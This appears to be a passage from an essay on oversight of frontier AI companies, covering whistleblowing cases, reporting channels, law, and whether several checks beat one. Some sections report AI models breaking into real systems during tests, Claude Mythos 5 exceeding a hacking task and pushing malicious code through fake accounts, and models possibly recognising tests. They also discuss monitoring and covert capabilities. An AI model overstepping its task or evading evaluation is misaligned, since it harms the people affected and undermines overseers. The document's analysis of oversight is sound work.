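A presidential commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, blamed this sequence of decisions. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to satisfy a major customer. Boisjoly and McDonald thought that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to show that it was unsafe.

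The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected much of this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers had not knowingly gambled with lives or broken NASA's rules. The O-rings had suffered damage on earlier flights, and each time Thiokol and NASA had analysed it and accepted the risk. Slightly worse damage on the next flight then looked normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the conference followed NASA's usual practice, in which managers questioned contractors harshly and expected them to support their claims with numbers. The engineers strongly suspected a problem, but their data were weak and they had accepted earlier flights with damaged rings.

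Protecting dissenters and letting them go over their managers' heads would help most if the commission is right. It wouldn't be enough if Vaughan is right, because people with authority heard the engineers and honestly found them unconvincing. Vaughan better explains why NASA had kept flying with damaged seals, but I think the commission better explains why Thiokol changed its recommendation in half an hour without any new measurements.

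The engineers also had stronger evidence than they realised. They had mostly discussed flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cold and warm weather. When the commission added the flights without damage, the pattern became much clearer. All four launches below 65°F had damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. A dissenter who had a day and a statistician's help might have found this before the launch, so a company that wants useful dissent should offer that kind of time and support. Vaughan's explanation is also a warning for safety teams, which could accept slightly weaker evidence for each new model without ever deciding to lower their standards.

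The shuttle did not fly again for 32 months, and Thiokol redesigned the joint. The company moved McDonald out of his job after he told the commission about the objections. Under pressure from Congress, it then reinstated him and put him in charge of the redesign. Some colleagues shunned Boisjoly after he testified, and he left the company. NASA now has a formal procedure for taking a dissenting opinion to the next level of management.

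### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost his family about 85 percent of its net worth.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision allowing it to. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. Executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew.

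According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports employees of AI companies, OpenAI dropped the clauses from later contracts and released former employees from their promises unless the promise was mutual. Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. No outcome is public.

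The exit agreements weakened a check by discouraging the people best placed to report that other checks had failed. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* about the GPT-4 test in India. If he had signed one and OpenAI had enforced it, the public might not have heard about the test from him.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with their boards, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publicly share confidential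 information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI agreed that debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. Companies have since improved their exit agreements and reporting channels, but no frontier company appears to have accepted the request about public disclosure. The companies' reluctance is understandable, because an employee would have to judge when the other routes had failed and which secrets the public needed to know.

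### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that Aschenbrenner had worked on the team for controlling future superhuman AI and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman the previous November. Silicon UK's *OpenAI fires researchers* adds that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

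Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast that June. He said he had written a memo that said OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and that the company gave him a warning for sharing it with some directors after a security incident. It later dismissed him for sending three outside researchers a safety document he had written, from which he said he had removed anything sensitive. He said that asking outsiders for comments was normal at OpenAI, and that the company told him the security memo was the reason it was dismissing him instead of warning him again.

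OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with how he described its security. It said it had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before he joined.

By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI punished him for using an internal route to the board, which was supposed to oversee management. OpenAI disputes this, and if it is right, no check failed. Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI has not published the document or its investigation. OpenAI later strengthened its security, but no public evidence connects this to the memo.

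### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI dismissed three more safety employees around the end of September 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

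The three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October. They give a separate account of each dismissal. Korbak had shared information with METR, which they say was his job, while OpenAI was still developing its rules for investigations like METR's. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. He had told his managers and some directors about this work and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

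Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes. All three deny being the source of an article in *The Information* about a technique that might make OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor.

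OpenAI answered the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

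The two sides may agree on much of what happened. Korbak shared information with METR, and Wang opened the email. The dispute is about whether the rules were clear and whether the employees followed them. OpenAI's rule against unauthorised disclosure could be clear in general but unclear about what the contact person for an outside investigation is allowed to tell the investigators.

OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees, and there is some evidence that it tolerates dissent. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about slowing the pace of frontier AI, and there seem to be no reports that the company punished anyone for signing. But other employees can't tell from an accusation without details what the company prohibits. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, its silence could make others afraid to talk to outside evaluators.

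OpenAI could fix this without revealing anything personal. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how its employees may work with outside safety groups. The company could publish which kinds of information employees may share with an evaluator, who can approve exceptions, and how to handle requests the rules don't cover.

No outside check is known to have failed in this case. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, had published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident in August, on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. The three former employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending or restricting METR's work. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied abandoning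 its safety commitments. In November, OpenAI signed new agreements with METR and three other evaluators.

OpenAI did not end the work, but under the November terms Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. These terms are clearer than the old practice but probably much narrower than what the three wanted. Neither side appears to have published further evidence about the dismissals since mid-October.

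### Reporting channels at the companies

Anthropic has a channel for staff to report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. They can report under their own names or anonymously, and can choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, a director must receive it. The policy has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive, who makes the final decision together with the officer.

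The company must investigate promptly, protect the person who made the report from retaliation and update the board on all reports every quarter. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which is useful when the rules are vague. The channel doesn't cover other misconduct, so it is not a complete whistleblowing policy. AIWI notes that outside research partners and evaluators seem to be able to use it.

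OpenAI's channel is broader. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed AI safety reports under violations of laws, regulations or company policies. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) adds a separate category for any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm. Employees can raise such a concern in ordinary discussion, with the Compliance team, or through an anonymous line. Compliance consults experts and can refer the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee.

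AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the expanded policy the most comprehensive that any frontier company had published. It found that OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed eight of 13 recommendations on the earlier version. But employees still had no right of appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee, and it was unclear whether they could enforce the company's promise not to retaliate in court.

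Other companies have published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) gave Google 4.9 out of ten, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, and scored three Chinese companies between zero and 0.5. A low score may partly reflect how little a company had published. The scores predate OpenAI's revised policy and Anthropic's current one.

### What the law protects

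| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Does it cover an honest disagreement when nobody broke a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Only if the danger is that serious |
| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors and others | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | Mostly not |
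| US securities law | Employees who report suspected violations, with conditions that vary by statute | Violations of securities law | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Possibly, if the danger is specific |

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, with stricter duties for those that also have large revenues (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). An employee who reports a catastrophic risk needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but doesn't have to prove it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in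 a single incident.

The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the authority to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to whoever used it, and report to their directors every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly promise the monthly updates or quarterly reports, though the company may provide them in practice.

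The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. OpenAI explains that people can also be protected if they go public after a report to the company or the authorities has failed, when the danger is imminent or manifest, or when reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a very poor assessment might itself be a breach. The directive might therefore protect an employee who thought a judgment call was reckless, but probably not one who merely thought it was wrong.

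No federal law specifically protects people who report AI risks. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to do this, but Congress does not appear to have passed it by the start of December 2026. Existing securities law can help if a company misleads investors about safety, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, one of the main statutes, doesn't protect people who report only inside their company. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

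None of these laws clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to METR or Apollo, because neither is a government body. OpenAI's promise about reports to outside authorities has the same limit. This gap is serious because outside evaluators can often understand the concern better than a state attorney general's office can.

### When nobody has broken a rule

Suppose an employee thinks the risk from a new model is moderate, but the executives have rated it low after following every step of the policy. Anthropic's reporting channel wouldn't obviously apply, because she isn't alleging a breach. She could comment on the draft Risk Report if she saw it in time, and her comments would go to the executives and the board. The company can't use a non-disparagement agreement to stop her from raising safety concerns publicly, though she would still have to keep its secrets.

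OpenAI's policy covers an employee who thinks a rating is wrong. But Compliance would mainly ask whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. If they had, it could close the matter without anyone deciding whether the rating was correct. OpenAI tells employees that disagreement alone "does not mean something has gone wrong" if a decision was well-intentioned, well-reasoned and properly debated. That is reasonable advice, but a careful group can still be wrong, and the employee may be the only person who has noticed.

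The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a better procedure for this kind of dispute. An employee who disagrees with an established technical position can file a differing professional opinion, even if nobody has done anything wrong. A panel, normally of three people, reviews it, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the places. A senior manager then decides in writing, and the employee can appeal. However, in a 2018 internal study, many employees who had used the agency's procedures for dissent said they had suffered for it.

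A frontier company could set up a similar panel that includes an outside expert. If the disagreement is about a release, the panel would need to finish before the launch, and its opinion should go to the board whether or not the executives accept it.

### What the known cases can establish

The public hears about only some disputes. Employees have no reason to call a journalist if their manager quickly fixes the problem, and those who fear dismissal may never speak up. The cases that become public are therefore probably worse than average, but may not be the worst. AIWI has documented what happened to six people who spoke out at AI and technology companies, and believes that anonymous disclosures through journalists now far outnumber public ones. Six cases are far too few to estimate how often companies retaliate or how often dissent prevents harm.

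AIWI cites research that over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. That doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator. If both routes were equally risky and about nine in ten whistleblowers reported internally, about nine in ten retaliation cases would still involve internal reporters.

Dissenters can also be wrong, and most of them may be when serious problems are rare. Suppose that one release in 50 has a serious flaw, that an employee would object to 80 percent of flawed releases, and that an employee would also object to 10 percent of safe ones. The chance that a given objection is right is

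0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1)

or about 14 percent. A company that rejected most such objections after looking into them would not be behaving badly. But an objection would make a serious flaw seven times as likely as it was before, which easily justifies a few days' investigation. A company that punishes people for mistaken objections will hear fewer of the correct ones, because nobody knows in advance which they are.

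Companies also have legitimate secrets, such as weaknesses in a model's biological safeguards. OpenAI (2026) still forbids employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A government office with technical staff and secure facilities could receive reports of such weaknesses without making them public. The law could protect anyone who took a serious disagreement to that office, even if the company had followed all its own rules.

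## Whether several checks are better than one

Any check can fail, so people often propose using several at once. For example, an internal red team, an outside evaluator and a board committee could all examine the same release. This helps less if they would miss the same problems, and each extra check also adds a chance of blocking a safe model.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies arrange their checks in "three lines of defence". The first line is the teams that make and sell a product, who manage its risks from day to day. The second line, usually risk managers and compliance staff, supports these teams and challenges their work. The third line, internal audit, assesses the other two and reports to the board instead of to management.

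*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies could use this model. Research leads would manage the risks of their own projects, and a chief risk officer would oversee the staff who challenge those leads. Internal auditors would look for weaknesses in the whole arrangement, for example by hiring a red team or finding ways around a safety policy.

Schuett argues that because directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, they need internal auditors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is in this position, since it has no publicly known staff of its own. Comments from Anthropic's internal reviewers reach the board, but normally after the executives have decided. An internal audit team could go to the board before they decide.

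The three lines of defence model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent said that their organisation followed it. One criticism is that risk staff may not realise they see only what the operating teams choose to show them. Schuett also quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya's criticism that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

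### The arithmetic of stacked checks

Suppose a company has three checks and each misses 30 percent of bad decisions. If their misses are unrelated, only 2.7 percent of bad decisions (0.3³) will get past all three.

Now suppose that 40 percent of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as a faulty test that all three rely on. The shared cause lets 12 percent of bad decisions past every check (0.4 × 0.3). Each check also misses 18 percent for reasons of its own, so the total that gets through is about 0.12 + 0.18³, or 12.6 percent. (This is a slight simplification, and an exact calculation gives 12.8 percent.)

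| Number of checks | Bad decisions that get through if misses are unrelated | If 20% of misses have a shared cause | If 40% of misses have a shared cause | Sound decisions wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.8% | 15.2% | 19% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.4% | 12.6% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 12.1% | 34.4% |

When 40 percent of misses are shared between checks, adding a fourth check hardly helps, just as a seventh colleague adds little to the judgment of six. Halving the shared misses helps much more than adding any number of similar checks.

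The last column assumes that every check has a veto and stops 10 percent of sound decisions, and that these mistakes are independent of one another. Three checks together then stop about 27 percent of sound decisions (1 − 0.9³). All the inputs are illustrative, because no frontier company appears to have measured how often its checks miss bad decisions or stop good ones.

Whether the extra vetoes are worth it depends on how rare bad decisions are. If one release in 50 is bad, going from one check to three in the 40 percent case would, in every 1,000 releases, stop about 3.5 more bad ones and wrongly stop about 168 more sound ones. That is worth it if a stop means another week of testing and a bad release could kill thousands of people, but not if each stop ends a useful product and most bad releases do little damage.

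A company could require two of the three checks to agree before it stops a release. This would cut false stops to 2.8 percent, but about 22 percent of bad decisions would get through even if the checks' misses were unrelated. A better compromise might be to let any one check delay a release briefly, to allow time to find stronger evidence, but require two to block it.

### What the checks have in common

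Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply similar reasoning to technical methods for AI safety. If ten protections each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, that chance is 10 percent, the same as with a single protection. Dung and Mai compared seven methods and tentatively concluded that many of them share ways of failing. Their analysis was theoretical, but some causes of shared failure among human reviewers are easy to identify.

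Several checks can miss the same problem if they all rely on evidence that the company supplies. The nonpublic evidence in METR's 2025 pilot review came from Anthropic, and Jurkovic and colleagues based their October 2026 review solely on the company's internal report. If Anthropic's staff had overlooked a problem when they wrote that report, the internal reviewers, METR and the board could all have missed it. The reviewers also come from a small professional circle and tend to trust the same methods.

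Shared tests can be faulty too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

The same case shows that a second check can help just by requiring staff to prepare material for an outsider. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, though it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

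A model that recognises tests could mislead every reviewer who relies on them. In a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. In a joint report, they might have settled on one explanation and hidden the uncertainty.

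Using AI models as extra reviewers may not solve the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model used as a judge favours models similar to it.

Extra checks also can't make up for a weakness they all share on any of the five questions about what makes a check effective. For example, three reviewers who report after a launch can't replace one who reports before it.

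### When extra checkers make each other worse

The arithmetic assumes that adding a check doesn't weaken the others. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts were urging the United States to put more guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that more guards could make a site less secure.

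Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards can reduce security. A new guard might be working for the attackers, and one traitor can defeat the whole force. Guards may also put in less effort if they expect their colleagues to act, which Sagan called social shirking. And managers who feel safer may take more risks. Similarly, at an AI company, each extra reviewer who sees secret evidence could leak it, reviewers might skim a section they know METR will also read, and executives might approve a riskier model because three groups have examined it.

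Some evidence suggests that guards can themselves be a danger. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. The figure leaves out the thefts that guards prevented, so it doesn't show that adding guards increased theft overall.

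Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of shirking. Genesis crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the reviewers missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. They may also have missed it because they all looked at the same drawings, which would be a shared cause rather than shirking.

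Whether adding guards helps depends heavily on how much each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's numerical example, in which one guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Two guards are then better than one, but six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. If the reduction is 5 percent, the force's effectiveness rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any realistic number of guards.

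Bunn pointed out that nobody had public data on the real size of the effect, and that extra people can also help each other. For instance, a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan later built a computer simulation in which adding guards backfired because of infiltrators. Shirking made the problem worse, but greater risk-taking did not cause a backfire by itself. The simulation used Sagan's assumptions, so it shows what follows from them but does not test whether they are true.

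Bunn suggested measuring the effect in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already hold. An AI company could similarly plant an error in a safety case, give it to panels of different sizes, and tell only some reviewers that others would check it too.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have better data, because mistakes with medicines are common enough to count. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies of the practice, only three of them good. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. Across the studies, nurses did between 52 and 97 percent of required checks. No study measured whether double-checking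 reduced harm to patients.

An earlier review, *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012), also found limited evidence. In an older comparison, nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without it, according to *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. The researchers who made that comparison doubted that the difference mattered much in practice.

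Many double-checks may fail because the second nurse doesn't check independently. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of them. Only 1 percent of these doses received an independent check. For 92.5 percent, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. These "primed" checks had no significant benefit. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

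When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and those doses were less likely to have errors. Nurses may have taken voluntary checks more seriously, or the more careful nurses may have chosen to do them.

A randomised trial published in 2026 tested independent checks using simulated patients and medicines with deliberate errors. The 82 nurses caught 66 percent of errors when they checked alone and 78 percent when two of them checked independently. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, each pair would have caught about 89 percent, so the second nurse added only about half the expected gain.

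Experienced nurses accounted for all of the improvement. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73 percent of errors alone and 67 percent in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. They also did worse as the first of two checkers than alone, which suggests they relied on their partner to catch what they missed.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that junior nurses can be reluctant to ask senior colleagues for a check, partly because they worry about seeming to question those colleagues' expertise. They also describe a Malaysian unit for newborn babies where a second nurse checked 79 percent of drug calculations before a training programme and only 5 percent a year later, mainly because no second nurse was free. At an American children's hospital, by contrast, staff built a second check of infusion pumps into their normal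 routine. The share of cases with a check rose from zero to 90 percent, and the checks caught four errors before they reached a patient.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient safety organisation, still supports selective use of independent double checks. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* objects to abandoning them because of weak research. This seems right, because most of the checks in Westbrook's study were not independent, and independent ones did help experienced nurses in the trial. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report was closer to a primed check, since METR had a draft of Anthropic's internal review before it finished its own.

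### Delay, competition and blurred responsibility

METR took about three weeks to review that report. Three such reviews would take about nine weeks if done one after another, but still about three if done at the same time. Simultaneous reviews also prevent reviewers from relying on an earlier reviewer's approval. The company would have to answer some questions three times, but that is a small amount of extra work.

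A company has more to lose from delay when a competitor could launch first. In 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that it could relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports. Anthropic's policy also allows arguments based on competitors' actions. Competition can therefore weaken several checks at once, because a rival's launch puts pressure on the safety team, the executives and the directors.

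Companies can accept some delay on their own. In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the pace of the company's work to stronger safeguards. But delay would be easier to accept if competitors had to wait too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by frontier companies, combined with government measures that change their incentives. A legal minimum review period would be one such measure, because no company could gain time by skipping the review.

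Extra checks can also make it unclear who is responsible. Schuett notes that two teams can each wrongly assume the other is dealing with a risk, and advises against splitting final responsibility between executives. A company can reduce this problem by assigning each reviewer particular claims to examine and publishing who examined what. A reviewer who knows that nobody else will read the monitoring logs has less reason to skim them. The claims that would be most dangerous if wrong should still have two independent reviewers, much as hospitals reserve double-checks for high-risk medicines.

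### Making failures less alike

Collecting evidence independently is probably the most valuable way to reduce shared failures, because a reviewer who reads only the company's evidence can't correct for what it leaves out. One evaluator could build its own tests while another randomly sampled the company's logs. For checks in hospitals, Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second nurse work from the original order and finish their own check before looking at the first nurse's. The main obstacle is that companies control access.

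Recording each reviewer's judgment before they see anyone else's takes much less work. Each reviewer would write down a conclusion, a probability and the main reasons, and someone outside the company would keep the record. This stops reviewers from copying one another, but it doesn't help if they have all read the same misleading report. METR wrote both its original and updated reviews of the February 2026 report on automated research after reading Anthropic's argument. A record of METR's judgment from before it read the argument would have shown how far the argument influenced it.

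Recorded forecasts work more slowly. Over time they can show which deciders and reviewers have good judgment, but they may not prevent the next mistake.

### Scoring forecasts about rare disasters

The Brier score is a common way to score a forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If a safety team says there is a 10 percent chance that attackers will break a safeguard within a month, the team scores 0.01 if the safeguard holds and 0.81 if it breaks. Over many forecasts, people can expect their best score if they state the probabilities they believe.

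Judging reviewers by comparing their predictions with outcomes doesn't work directly for catastrophes. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent per release and another puts it at 1 percent. Even after 100 releases without a catastrophe, the evidence would favour the first reviewer by only about 2.5 to 1.

The solution is to forecast events that would come before a catastrophe. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, did this for nuclear war, which has never happened between two nuclear powers. His *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012) divides one route to war into four steps: an event that could start a crisis over Cuba, the crisis itself, the use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war. The early steps have happened before, so their rates are easier to estimate.

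A similar chain for an AI model inside a company might begin with a harmful action that nobody authorised. Monitoring then misses the action for a day, the model reaches a critical system, and staff fail to undo the damage in time. If the first step has a 50 percent chance of happening in a year, and the later steps have chances of 20, 5 and 10 percent, each given the steps before it, the whole sequence has a 0.05 percent chance. These numbers are also invented. But if a year's records showed that monitoring missed 60 percent of such actions instead of 20, the estimated chance of catastrophe would triple, even if no catastrophe had occurred.

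Companies can turn other claims into questions with clear answers. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argues that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Such a claim needs a probability, a date and an event that would count against it.

| Claim in a safety argument | A question that someone could score |
|---|---|
| The model can't do much secretly | Will an outside evaluator get it to complete a hidden task undetected in more than 5 percent of attempts within three months? |
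| Monitoring would catch sabotage | Will a red team carry out a planted act of sabotage without an alert within two weeks? |
| Safeguards cover every way of using the model | Will an audit find any platform without them by the end of the year? |
| The model behaves well in internal use | Will staff confirm a serious unauthorised action in the next six months? |

Near misses can be hard to interpret. Hudson Institute discusses what Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls," in which a corrected false nuclear alarm could show either that the safeguards work or that they nearly failed. Forecasters should therefore say beforehand what they would conclude from such an event. If a person stops a dangerous action only because they happened to be looking, the incident should count against a claim that monitoring is reliable.

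The company shouldn't write all the questions, because it could choose easy ones, and it shouldn't decide the answers alone. A team that had forecast no serious incidents would have a reason to call the next incident minor. An outside evaluator could write questions and decide the answers. There also need to be enough questions to tell overconfidence from bad luck. A forecaster who was right to be 90 percent sure of each of 100 unrelated answers would have only about a 2 percent chance of getting 83 or fewer correct. With ten questions, only severe overconfidence would be detectable.

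Good scores on these questions wouldn't guarantee good judgment about catastrophes, partly because a disaster could happen in a way nobody had listed. Bad scores would be more informative, because an executive who repeatedly underestimates how often safeguards fail shouldn't be trusted when they say the remaining risk is very low.

If the executives, the safety team and the outside reviewers all answered the same questions separately, their answers would also show how often the groups make the same mistakes. Whoever appoints the next reviewer could then look for someone who makes mistakes on different questions than the safety team does.
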